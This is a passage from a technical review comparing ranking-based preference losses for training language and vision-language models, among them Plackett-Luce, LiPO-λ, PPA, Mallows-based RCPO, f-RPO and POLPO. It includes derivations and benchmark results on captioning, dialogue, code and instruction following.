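Relevance measures whether the statements are accurate. For PerceptionLM, DPO adds 0.85 points to the original model's relevance score, and the ranking loss adds another 0.10. MPO trains on the same captions as the ranking loss but does no better than DPO, so the extra captions seem to help only when the loss uses their order. This supports full rankings more clearly than the PRO or LAIR results did, possibly because the lower ranks in a chain are exact, whereas a reward model may order mediocre images almost arbitrarily.

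However, the advantage is small. Claude had also made the training data, so the researchers repeated the grading with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which gave lower marks but again put the ranking model first for relevance. In a human comparison on 100 videos, people preferred the ranking model's captions to DPO's 56% of the time and to MPO's 53%. With so few videos, both figures are compatible with an even split. The ranking model won by more, 61% and 60%, when DPO and MPO learned from captions with separate errors instead of chains, but those larger margins reflect the data as well as the loss.

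Results on other tests were mixed. On the ARGUS benchmark's measure of false statements, where lower is better, PerceptionLM scored 0.562 with ranking and 0.570 with DPO. On 2,000 multiple-choice questions with paragraph-long answers, PerceptionLM scored 64.4% with both methods, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 83.2% with ranking and 82.6% with DPO. Longer chains generally produced better captions in both models.

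Blume and colleagues also turned chains into questions. For yes/no questions, they ranked the same answer, "no", across questions that were increasingly wrong about the video, since a model should deny a badly wrong claim more confidently than a nearly correct one. DPO's derivation does not cover this, because the normalisers of different questions do not cancel, but the method seems to work anyway. On a test of matching captions to videos, PerceptionLM's score rose from 43.3% to 62.6% with chains of multiple-choice answers, and to 64.3% when yes/no chains replaced some of them.

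### Training the part of the model that sees

A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which converts the video into numbers, and a language model, which turns those numbers and the prompt into text. Developers commonly freeze the encoder during preference training and adjust only the language model. Blume and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on PE-Video both ways:

| Training | Relevance, encoder frozen | Relevance, encoder trained | Detail, encoder frozen | Detail, encoder trained |
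|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 7.31 | 7.34 | 7.24 | 7.25 |
| Pairwise DPO | 7.33 | 7.35 | 7.23 | 7.25 |
| Ranking | 7.34 | 7.46 | 7.25 | 7.40 |

With a frozen encoder, ranking has almost no advantage over DPO or even supervised training. Its whole lead in this model comes from letting the encoder change. This makes sense if the encoder discards some of the details that distinguish the captions. If the colour of a coat never reaches the language model, for example, training can only teach the model to guess common colours, and a ranking of five captions then contains little more information than a pair. The pattern is the same for the order of events, where ranking's score rose from 7.64 to 7.75 and DPO's stayed level. The test covered only one model, and all the scores come from automatic grading.

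### Noisy votes and clean errors

The constructed order is mostly reliable. A person inspected 100 chains and found that each caption was less accurate than the last in 89 of them. In eight of the other 11, the starting caption already contained a mistake, and the degradation caused the remaining three failures. There is no comparable figure for votes on images, because there is no correct order to check them against when users want different things.

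The drawback of constructed errors is that what a model learns depends on the mix chosen. When Blume and colleagues let Claude pick the errors, it mostly changed objects and their attributes. PerceptionLM trained on those chains scored lower than with errors drawn from the fixed list, both for describing events in the right order (7.62 against 7.93) and for relevance (7.48 against 7.67). A model may still learn more than the chosen errors cover. The captions in a chain stay the same length, so they don't train a model to avoid omissions, yet ranking reduced PerceptionLM's omissions on ARGUS slightly more than DPO did (0.786 against 0.806, where lower is better).

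Inserted errors may also differ from the mistakes the model would make by itself. To test this, Blume and colleagues had PerceptionLM write five captions per video and trained it on pairs of these captions judged by GPT-OSS-20B. Training on chains made by GPT-OSS-20B gave higher relevance, 5.27 against 5.12 for the better version of the pairwise method, and slightly lower fluency. Because training used a ranking loss for the chains and a pairwise loss for the pairs, the comparison does not show which kind of mistake is more useful to learn from.

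The model also can't learn from a chain of captions whether a wrong colour is worse than a missing dog, because each caption has all the errors of the one above it and one more. Users comparing two images for the same caption often have to make that kind of trade-off, for example when one image is more attractive and the other shows the right number of objects. Their votes are inconsistent, but they contain information about how people weigh the two.

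## The Plackett-Luce loss compared with other ways to learn from rankings

The broadest controlled comparison of training losses for text is *LiPO*, which Liu and colleagues published at the NAACL conference in 2025. They trained the same model on the same ranked responses, once with each of seven losses, most of which come from research on search engines.

### Seven losses on the same lists

The policy was T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters that had already learned by imitation to summarise Reddit posts or to answer users' questions. It wrote eight responses to each prompt. A second model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human choices, compared every pair of responses and estimated each one's chance of winning. The label ψ of a response is its average chance of winning across these comparisons.

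All seven losses use the DPO score with β = 0.05. Two of them are pointwise, meaning that they push each response's score towards a value set by its own label. Two go through every pair in the list: the logistic loss, which is pairwise DPO, and a hinge loss from a method called SLiC, which stops pushing once the better response leads by 1. The other three are listwise. The table shows how often the trained model's output beat the reference text in the dataset, according to the labelling model and to PaLM 2, a separate language model from Google:

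| Loss | Summaries, labelling model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, labelling model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, squared error | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Pointwise, sigmoid | 64.1% | 49.3% | 71.4% | 25.7% |
| Listwise, softmax | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| Pairwise, hinge | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| Pairwise, logistic (DPO) | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
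| Listwise, Plackett-Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| Listwise, LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

PaLM 2's judgements are better evidence than the labelling model's, because Liu and colleagues also used the labelling model to choose which version of each trained model to keep. In PaLM 2's judgements, the Plackett-Luce loss is level with pairwise DPO on summaries and 1.5 points behind on dialogue, where the 95% confidence intervals of about ±1 point just overlap.

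The weakest losses have targets that are poorly suited to this kind of data. Squared error pulls each score towards its label, so it trains the model to make even a mediocre response, with a label of 0.5, exp(0.5/0.05) ≈ 22,000 times as probable as under the reference model. The softmax loss gives each response a target share of the softmax probability in proportion to its label. The eight labels add up to about 4, so the target is only about 23% for a response that beats all the others, compared with 12.5% for an average one. Liu and colleagues note that this loss works best when only a few items have a positive label, as with clicks on search results.

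### Near-ties and the λ weight

Liu and colleagues object that the Plackett-Luce loss ignores the size of the labels. Three responses with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 give exactly the same loss as three with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 if the policy's scores are the same. The first list has a good, a middling and a terrible response, while the labels in the second are so close that their order is little better than random. Pairwise DPO also ignores label size. PRO's temperature was an earlier attempt to address this problem.

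LiPO-λ multiplies the logistic loss of each pair by a weight. The formula comes from LambdaLoss, a framework for training search engines:

$$L_\lambda=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1+\exp(-(s(i)-s(j)))\big)\Big]$$

$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau(i))}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau(j))}\right|$$

Here τ(i) is the place of response i when the current policy's scores sort the list. The first factor grows with the difference between the labels, and the second with the importance of the two places. (Another base for the logarithm would only rescale every weight.) The product has a simple meaning. Search engineers measure a ranking by its discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, which adds up the value of every item after dividing it by a discount that grows down the list:

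$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\tau(i))}$$

If responses i and j swapped places in the policy's ranking, the DCG would change by exactly Δ_ij.

Call the three responses A, B and C, from best to worst. In the first list, the labels of A and C give a first factor of 2^0.99 − 2^0.01 = 0.979. If the policy puts A first and C third, the second factor is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the weight is 0.49. In the second list, the same two places give a weight of only 0.0098, one-fiftieth as much. The table gives the weights of all the pairs:

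| Pair | Labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01; policy's order C, B, A | Same labels; policy's order A, B, C | Labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49; policy's order A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.075 | 0.211 | 0.0036 |
| B and C | 0.150 | 0.053 | 0.0013 |
| A and C | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.0098 |

The first two columns differ only in the policy's ranking. In the Plackett-Luce loss, the labels fix the order of the stages, whatever the policy currently prefers. LiPO-λ takes the places from the policy's current ranking, so its weights change as the policy learns. While the policy wrongly ranks C first, the pair B and C has twice the weight of the pair A and B. Once the order is right, the pair A and B, which decides first place, has four times the weight of the pair B and C. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on search which found that ranks based on the model's own predictions make training smoother. These ranks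 carry no information at the first step, because every score is still zero.

The discount heavily favours the top of the list. With eight responses, the second factor is 21 times as large for the pair in first and second place as for the pair in seventh and eighth, whereas a margin that depends on rank distance is the same for all neighbouring pairs. Favouring the top makes sense for a chatbot that shows its user a single answer.

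Pairwise DPO and the Plackett-Luce loss both improved when lists contained more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving steadily as the lists grew. Replacing either factor of LiPO-λ's weight with a constant made the results worse.

Human raters chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three in 40% of cases, against 19% for pairwise DPO and 16% for the Plackett-Luce loss, with no clear preference in the rest. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. The advantage was smaller when the policy had 11 billion parameters. LiPO-λ led pairwise DPO by 1.0 to 1.4 points in evaluations by PaLM 2, and raters chose its summaries 27% of the time, against 25% for pairwise DPO.

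Liu and colleagues also tried rankings made directly by people, with three responses per prompt. Converting these rankings gives every list the labels 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, so the weight no longer reflects whether two responses were nearly tied or clearly different. LiPO-λ still came first with a win rate of 27.1%, followed by pairwise DPO with 25.5% and the Plackett-Luce loss with 23.5%. However, there were only 155 test prompts, so each gap amounts to two or three answers.

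### How much a full ranking can gain in theory

LiPO's tie between pairwise DPO and the Plackett-Luce loss may seem to conflict with the proof by Zhu and colleagues that the full ranking gives the more precise estimate of the reward. The two results are compatible because the theoretical advantage is small. With n rankings and a reward that is a linear function of d features, both methods satisfy a bound of the same form, with probability at least 1 − δ:

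$$\text{estimation error}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Four times as many rankings therefore halve the bound for either method.

The full ranking's advantage in variance is easy to work out when all K candidates are equally good. If the judges follow the Plackett-Luce model, the variance with split pairs, divided by the variance with full rankings, is

$$\frac{4(K+1)}{3K}\cdot\frac{K-H_K}{K-1},\qquad H_K=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$$

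For K = 2 this equals 1, because a ranking of two candidates is a single pair. Splitting rankings into pairs requires about 4% more rankings to reach the same precision when K = 3, and 13% more when K = 8. The increase stays below 34% even for very long lists. Differences in quality between candidates would change these numbers, but a 13% difference in the data needed would be easy to miss in an experiment like LiPO's.

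A better estimate of the reward doesn't guarantee a better policy either. Zhu and colleagues prove, for pairwise data, that in some problems a policy that always picks the output with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1, however much data there is. Outputs that rarely appear in the data have unreliable estimates, and the policy may pick one whose estimate is far too high. Lowering the estimates for these outputs fixes the problem for both pairs and rankings, and the gap to the best policy then shrinks at the rate given above.

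### Ranked clips of robot movements

Lists can be useful even when the loss is pairwise. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024), a simulated robot arm has to learn tasks such as pressing a button or closing a box. A judge, which in most tests is a program with access to the true reward, compares two short clips of movement and picks the better one or declares a tie. A reward model learns from these judgments, and the robot then learns from the reward model.

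The usual procedure asks the judge to compare two new clips in every question. LiRE instead builds a ranked list by comparing each new clip with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until the new clip's place is known. A hundred questions are enough to rank about 47 clips. Because the ranking implies many comparisons the judge never made, each question yields about 11 training pairs.

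Choi and colleagues compared fresh pairs with ranked lists, using 500 questions and the same pairwise loss for both. The average success rate over eight tasks was 54% with fresh pairs and 75% with ranked lists, a gain that came from the choice of questions. When they replaced the pairwise loss with a listwise one on the same lists, the average fell to 67%. With 1,000 questions, the average was 83% with the pairwise loss and 70% with the listwise loss.

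One task, pressing a button behind a wall, distorts the first comparison because it succeeded 79% of the time with the pairwise loss and 18% with the listwise one. Without that task, both losses average 74% with 500 questions, but the pairwise loss still leads by six points with 1,000. The listwise loss was better with both budgets at sweeping an object away and sweeping it into a hole, and with the smaller budget at closing a box.

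This also isn't a true test of the Plackett-Luce loss. Choi and colleagues start with the Plackett-Luce model, but they aim to match two distributions over all possible rankings. That would take too much computation, so they take ten clips at a time and match only each clip's probability of coming first. This is close to the softmax loss that did poorly in LiPO.

### Training on a ranking metric

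LiPO-λ weights an ordinary pairwise loss by changes in DCG. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) instead uses NDCG, which is DCG divided by its highest possible value, as the training objective.

NDCG gives little weight to the order of nearly tied responses, as Liu and colleagues wanted. If the policy ranks responses labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 in reverse, NDCG drops from 1 to 0.61. If it reverses responses labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, NDCG drops only to 0.99.

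NDCG changes only in jumps, as does the count of wrongly ordered lists behind ListMLE, so Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA) replaces sorting with a smooth approximation. For each place in the list, it uses the scores to give every response a probability of being there, computes the expected value in that place, and applies the usual discount. Lowering a temperature setting makes the sorting sharper and brings the loss closer to the true NDCG, but the results got worse. Zhao and colleagues point out that a sharp version has flat regions with no gradient, and that it forces apart good responses of nearly equal quality.

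They compared PPA with other losses on lists of eight responses that a reward model had scored. The table gives the average win rate against the starting model, over four tests for the small Qwen2-0.5B and three for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 58.7% | 69.0% |
| Hinge on all pairs | 59.7% | 69.4% |
| Plackett-Luce | 58.2% | 69.0% |
| LiPO-λ | 58.8% | 68.3% |
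| PPA | 60.2% | 70.4% |

The Plackett-Luce loss is again level with pairwise DPO or slightly behind. LiPO-λ no longer has the clear lead on dialogue that it had in Liu and colleagues' study, and it comes last on the larger model. PPA is ahead of the hinge loss by only 0.5 and 1.0 points. In a human evaluation with 100 comparisons per opponent, raters preferred PPA's answers to DPO's 55% of the time and to LiPO-λ's 54% of the time, neither of which is distinguishable from an even split.

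The number of responses mattered more than the number of comparisons among them. On Qwen2-0.5B, DPO averaged 57.1% when trained only on the best and worst of the eight responses, and 58.1% when trained on the best paired with each of the other seven. Training on all 28 pairs raised the average only slightly further, to 58.7%.

### Choice models based on ranks alone

LiPO-λ and PPA add information about gaps to the ranking, whereas *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) gets good results by discarding gaps even from its model of the judge. Its framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), relies on the fact that DPO's derivation needs only a formula for the probability of a judge's answer, given the rewards. Any tractable choice model can supply one. The answer may be a single favourite, the top few candidates in order, or a full ranking.

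They test two models. One is the multinomial logit, which gives the Plackett-Luce loss, cut off after the first k stages if the judge names only the top k. The other belongs to the Mallows family, in which there is one true order and a ranking becomes less probable the further it departs from that order. In their version, called Mallows-RMJ, the probability that a judge picks candidate i from a set of K depends only on d(i), the number of candidates in the set that are truly better:

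$$P(i)=\frac{\phi^{\,d(i)}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{K-1}},\qquad 0<\phi<1$$

A small φ means a reliable judge. With φ = 0.5, the best of three candidates is chosen with probability 4/7, the second with 2/7 and the third with 1/7, however much they differ in quality. The model does not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. In this example, the best candidate is four times as likely to be chosen as the third when the second is available, but only twice as likely when the second is removed.

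To turn this into a loss for a judge who names one favourite, Tang and Feng count the candidates that the policy scores above the favourite. They replace the count with a smooth sum of sigmoids:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\phi(x)\sum_{j=2}^{K}\sigma\big(s(j)-s(1)\big)\Big]$$

The factor −log φ(x) gives more weight to prompts on which judges should agree. The researchers estimate it from the spread of the model's own predictions.

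The Mallows loss treats large ranking errors very differently from pairwise DPO. When two candidates have equal scores, DPO pushes them apart with a strength of 0.5 and the Mallows loss with 0.25, before the factor for the prompt. If the policy scores the wrong candidate higher by 5, DPO's push rises to 0.99, while the Mallows loss's falls to 0.007. The Mallows loss therefore acts mainly on pairs with close scores and has little effect on pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. This helps when the label is wrong, but when the label is right, it leaves the policy's worst errors mostly uncorrected. Tang and Feng suggest that relying on order alone makes the method robust to noise.

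Their main experiment fine-tunes Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses that a reward model ranked. In the lists, each prompt has five responses:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| SimPO, one pair | 44.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| Plackett-Luce, favourite only | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
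| Plackett-Luce, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Mallows, one pair | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Mallows, favourite only | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

The Mallows loss with the top two beats ordinary DPO by 13 points on the uncorrected win rate, but by less than one point after the correction for length, so longer answers probably account for much of the apparent gain. SimPO has the highest corrected win rate. On Arena-Hard, the Mallows loss leads DPO by 4.6 points. Results on other models are also mixed. With Mistral-7B, the Mallows loss has the highest scores on AlpacaEval 2 but is behind SimPO on Arena-Hard, 16.9% to 19.3%.

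This study gives the strongest result in favour of the Plackett-Luce loss over pairwise training. Using rankings that gave the top two of five responses, models trained with the loss scored 7 to 9 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained with DPO on the pairs implied by the same rankings. In LiPO, the two methods performed equally well, possibly because LiPO handled all the pairs from a list together. If Tang and Feng fed the pairs to DPO as separate examples, the model may have overfitted, as InstructGPT's reward model did.

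Training on more of the ranking did not always improve results. For the Mallows loss on five responses, the uncorrected win rate was 51.2% with only the favourite, 53.0% with the top two, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the full order. These differences are within the sampling error, but there is no sign that including the lower places helped. Tang and Feng argue that the top responses are fairly easy to identify, whereas the order of the rest is harder to judge and adds noise.

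### Ranked divergences

In October 2026, Haldar, Xing and Song's *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* replaced the model of the judge with a comparison between two populations of responses. High-ranked responses are common in the aligned population, and low-ranked responses are common in the unaligned one. Training estimates how far apart the two are, and the estimate determines which responses the policy learns to favour. The distance can be measured with any of many f-divergences, which are statistical measures of distance between distributions. Each gives its own loss, and the family of losses is called f-RPO.

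To build the populations, the method draws a rank i with probability ρ(i), proportional to K − i, and then a lower-ranked alternative j with probability q(j | i), proportional to the rank distance j − i. The first response goes into the aligned population and the second into the unaligned one. With total variation as the divergence, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{TV}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\rho(i)\Big(-\sigma(s(i))+\sum_{j=i+1}^{K}q(j\mid i)\,\sigma(s(j))\Big)\right]$$

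For five candidates, adding up the terms shows how strongly the loss pulls each score up or down at the start of training. The Plackett-Luce loss pulls in almost the same proportions, shown here on a matching scale:

| Rank | f-RPO, total variation | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 2 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| 3 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| 4 | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| 5 | −0.54 | −0.64 |

The losses begin to differ later because the total-variation loss contains no differences between scores. Each candidate has its own term, measured against the reference model, where the score is zero. The total-variation loss is lowest when the top three candidates have become more probable than they were under the reference model. This gives it some protection, which the Plackett-Luce loss lacks, against the collapse in probability that the driving and caption studies countered with a likelihood term.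 The reverse Kullback-Leibler version penalises a drop in the best candidate's score even more sharply, but it does not limit how far the worst candidate's score can fall.

Haldar and colleagues trained base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on rankings of five responses. The table gives the share of AlpacaEval instructions on which the trained model beat its own starting point, without a correction for length:

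| Training | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Mallows | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |

The Plackett-Luce loss comes last on all four models. However, all the methods shared one learning rate and one β, and a setting that suits one loss may be too weak or too strong for another.

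The same study compares the Plackett-Luce loss with pairwise DPO over an equal number of training steps, where each step covers 16 rankings or the 160 pairs they contain. It measures the rank correlation between the policy's order and the reward model's, which is 1 for perfect agreement. On Qwen 0.5B, the correlation was 0.113 with the Plackett-Luce loss and 0.100 with pairwise DPO. The corresponding figures were 0.047 and 0.042 on Qwen 1.5B, and 0.453 and 0.448 on Qwen 7B. The differences on the 0.5B and 7B models are larger than the variation between runs, but they are small, as the theory of split pairs would predict.

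These rankings were unusually clean. The researchers started with 3,854 complete lists and kept only those in which each response scored at least half a point higher than the next on the reward model's scale. This removed 41% of the lists, including 444 in which the reward model had given two neighbouring responses the same score.

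## Rankings that are incomplete or contain errors

Haldar and colleagues got clean rankings by discarding two in every five lists. A developer who wants to keep such lists faces two problems. Sometimes the automatic checks give no reason to prefer one candidate to another, because each does something the other fails to do, and sometimes they give the wrong order. Two methods from 2026 each address one of these problems, and both keep the Plackett-Luce model.

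### Candidates that pass different checks

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (November 2026) concerns tasks with several automatic checks, called verifiers. For example, a program may have to pass a dozen tests, or an answer may have to stay under 200 words and avoid commas. Developers usually combine the results into a single reward, either the share of checks passed or 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. The paper's method, Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), instead compares candidates by Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more.

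Suppose a language model writes three programs to find the largest number in a list, and two checks test them:

| Program | List of negative numbers | Empty list |
|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail |
| B | fail | pass |
| C | fail | fail |

A and B both dominate C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because each passes a check that the other fails. This partial order is compatible with two full rankings: A, B, C and B, A, C.

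The pass rate gives the same comparisons here, since A and B each pass one of the two checks. With a third check that only A passes, the pass rate puts A ahead of B, but Pareto dominance still leaves them unranked because B is still the only program that can handle an empty list. The all-or-nothing reward gives all three programs 0 in both cases.

### Adding up the compatible rankings

The Plackett-Luce model gives probabilities to full rankings, and a partial order is not one. POLPO therefore adds up the probabilities of all the full rankings σ that are compatible with the partial order, and takes the negative logarithm of the sum:

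$$L_{\mathrm{partial}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_{\sigma\ \text{compatible}}P(\sigma)\Big]$$

The scores inside P are the same as in DPO. In *Learning Plackett-Luce Mixtures from Partial Preferences*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) had already used the sum to fit ranking models to incomplete data. POLPO applies it to a policy that keeps generating new candidates.

If A, B and C have the weights 5, 3 and 2 from the first example of the Plackett-Luce model, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.300 and B, A, C has 0.214, so the partial order that places both A and B above C has probability 0.514. Treating the two comparisons with C as independent would give 5/7 × 3/5 = 0.429. The true probability is higher because if C ranks below one of the other items, it is more likely to rank below the other too.

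When one candidate is correct and two are wrong, the sum becomes very simple. The compatible rankings put the correct candidate first and the wrong ones in either order. If the correct one has weight 5, this gives

$$\frac{5}{10}\cdot\frac{3}{5}+\frac{5}{10}\cdot\frac{2}{5}=\frac{5}{10}$$

After the first choice, the two ways of finishing the ranking have probabilities that add up to 1, so only the first choice matters. With y(1) as the correct candidate, the probability is a single softmax:

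$$\frac{\exp s(1)}{\exp s(1)+\exp s(2)+\exp s(3)}$$

When a judge named only a favourite, Tang and Feng used just the first stage of the Plackett-Luce loss. For three items with equal scores, this stage gives the favourite a probability of 1/3, whereas two independent comparisons would give 1/4.

A developer could instead put the two wrong candidates in an arbitrary order and use the ordinary listwise loss. The next table compares the pushes on the scores when all three are equal:

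| Candidate | Wrong ones left unranked | Wrong ones in an arbitrary order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| First wrong one | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| Second wrong one | −0.33 | −0.83 |

The arbitrary order raises the score of a wrong candidate for no reason.

If no candidate dominates another, every full ranking is compatible and the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the scores are, so the loss is always log 1 = 0 and its gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero for the score of any single candidate that neither dominates another nor is dominated. Suppose program 1 passes the first two of three tests, program 3 passes only the first, and program 2 passes only the third. Program 1 dominates program 3, and program 2 can go anywhere in the ranking. The Plackett-Luce probability that program 1 ranks ahead of program 3 depends only on their own two weights, so the score of program 2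 does not affect the loss.

### Computing the sum

Eight candidates have 40,320 possible rankings and sixteen have about 21 trillion, so listing the compatible ones soon becomes impossible. POLPO works with sets of candidates instead. Let H(R) be the probability that the candidates in a set R come out in an allowed order, and let M(R) be the members of R that no other member dominates. Only a member of M(R) may come next, which gives

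$$H(R)=\sum_{i\in M(R)}\frac{\exp s(i)}{\sum_{j\in R}\exp s(j)}\;H(R\setminus\{i\}),\qquad H(\varnothing)=1$$

For programs A, B and C, the calculation starts with the smaller sets. H is 3/5 for B and C, because B has to come first, and 5/7 for A and C. For all three, H is 5/10 × 3/5 + 3/10 × 5/7 = 0.514, as before. The denominators include C even though C cannot come next while A or B remains. Without C, the probability would always be 1 and the model would learn nothing.

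Many rankings share the same remaining set, and the program computes H only once for each set. The coding experiments used eight candidates, which have 256 sets, and the loss added less than 0.1% to the training time. The number of sets doubles with each extra candidate, reaching 65,536 for sixteen, and the researchers skipped any group in which more than 16 candidates needed this calculation together.

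Summing over every order consistent with an incomplete ranking takes too much computation for longer lists. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) notes that general partial orders are so hard to handle that most earlier work kept to special cases, such as pairs or the top few items in order. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2020) addresses another special case, in which the items fall into ordered groups with no order inside a group. It replaces the sum with a numerical integral, so computation time grows with the cube of the size of the largest group that needs calculating, instead of its factorial.

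Sampling is the more general alternative. The 2019 study on partial preferences draws full rankings that agree with each partial order, fits the model to them and repeats both steps. The easiest way to draw the rankings is to insert items one at a time wherever the comparisons allow, but this gives the wrong frequencies. In the study's three-item example, this method produces one ranking two-thirds of the time, although that ranking has a probability of one-third under the model. The study corrects this with a Markov chain that accepts or rejects each proposed ranking, but a second sampler, which draws random utilities for the items, worked better.

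*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the sum with a method called GraphDPO. Each candidate that beats at least one other gets its own softmax over itself and the candidates it beats, and GraphDPO averages the resulting losses. In the paper's experiments the candidates form ordered groups, so computation grows only linearly with K. With one correct candidate, GraphDPO and POLPO have the same loss. With two correct and one wrong, GraphDPO treats the two wins as separate events, with a combined probability of 1/4 at equal scores instead of 1/3. The two losses differed by more than a constant factor in 80% to 90% of the coding groups that contained a comparison.

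### Tests on code and instructions

The cleanest test of POLPO is a toy version of FizzBuzz, a standard programming exercise in which a program prints "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. A small policy fills in three divisors and three outputs. The largest version allows about 5.5 million programs, two of which are correct. Each input from 1 to 60 is a separate check.

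In all 15 runs, five for each of three pairs of divisors, POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program after about 100,000 sampled programs. The main baseline was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average of its group. GRPO never reached 90% within 512,000 programs with the all-or-nothing reward, but it did in seven of the 15 runs with the pass rate as its reward.

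With divisors 3 and 11, 33 is the only one of the 60 inputs that is a multiple of both. After 153,600 programs, GRPO trained on the pass rate passed 98% of the checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right, compared with 99.3% for POLPO. A version of POLPO that ranked programs by pass rate also did worse than the original, needing more samples for two of the divisor pairs and failing in two of five runs for the third. Since the two versions of POLPO differed only in how they compared programs, this is good evidence for using Pareto dominance, at least on a task where a single rare check blocks complete success.

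The tests on language models used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and the introductory problems from APPS, a collection of competition exercises. Each model wrote eight programs per problem. The table gives the share of test problems on which the trained model's program passed every test:

| Training | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | APPS, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
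| None | 30.0% | 62.4% | 20.5% |
| GRPO, all or nothing | 41.5% | 66.5% | 23.6% |
| GRPO, pass rate | 42.5% | 66.6% | 23.3% |
| REINFORCE++, all or nothing | 40.3% | 64.8% | 24.3% |
| GraphDPO | 41.3% | 65.9% | 21.8% |
| DPO on all dominance pairs | 39.7% | 66.3% | 21.7% |
| POLPO, ranked by pass rate | 42.0% | 67.4% | – |
| POLPO | 44.7% | 67.9% | 25.9% |

REINFORCE++ resembles GRPO but standardises rewards over the whole batch. GraphDPO used the same Pareto comparisons as POLPO, but not the verified solutions that its designers sometimes add to each list.

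POLPO comes first in every column, by small margins. The MBPP figures are averages of three runs, with a standard deviation of half a point to two points for most methods. The APPS result comes from one run, in which POLPO solved 16 more of the 1,000 problems than the next best method. After training on a third dataset, AceCode, POLPO tied with GRPO on the original HumanEval benchmark and solved three more of its 164 problems under stricter tests.

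On MBPP, chance differences between runs are a likelier explanation for POLPO's lead over its pass-rate version than the researchers' view that Pareto comparisons are more informative. With only three tests per problem, a program that passes more tests than another nearly always passes all the tests the other does, so the two rules agree. By the paper's count, at most about 2% of the groups for the 4-billion-parameter model mixed ranked and conflicting pairs, and at most another 1% had only conflicting pairs. The two versions therefore learned from identical comparisons in roughly 97% of groups, yet the average share of tests passed was 75.5% for one and 71.9% for the other.

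The case for the summed likelihood has a similar weakness. GRPO-Pareto, a version of GRPO, gives each candidate a fixed weight equal to the push POLPO would give it if all scores were equal. It reached only 40.5% and 66.2% on MBPP, and the researchers conclude that the likelihood matters as well as the comparisons. But POLPO uses a β of 0.001, so the probability of one response relative to another has to grow by a factor of about 10^954 before the odds between them reach nine to one. The scores therefore probably stayed close to zero, where POLPO's pushes hardly differ from the fixed ones. GRPO-Pareto also used a learning rate 2.5 to 5 times lower and divides each response's signal by its length. Either difference could account for the gap.

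On instruction following, the comparisons seem to matter more than the loss. IFM5 has prompts with one to five constraints, MulDimIF has up to eight, and MathIF adds constraints on wording or format to maths questions. The table shows how often a response satisfied every constraint and, for MathIF, also gave the right answer:

| Training | IFM5 | MulDimIF | MathIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 57.3% | 6.2% |
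| GRPO, all or nothing | 56.4% | 88.3% | 22.6% |
| GRPO, pass rate | 57.1% | 89.1% | 30.7% |
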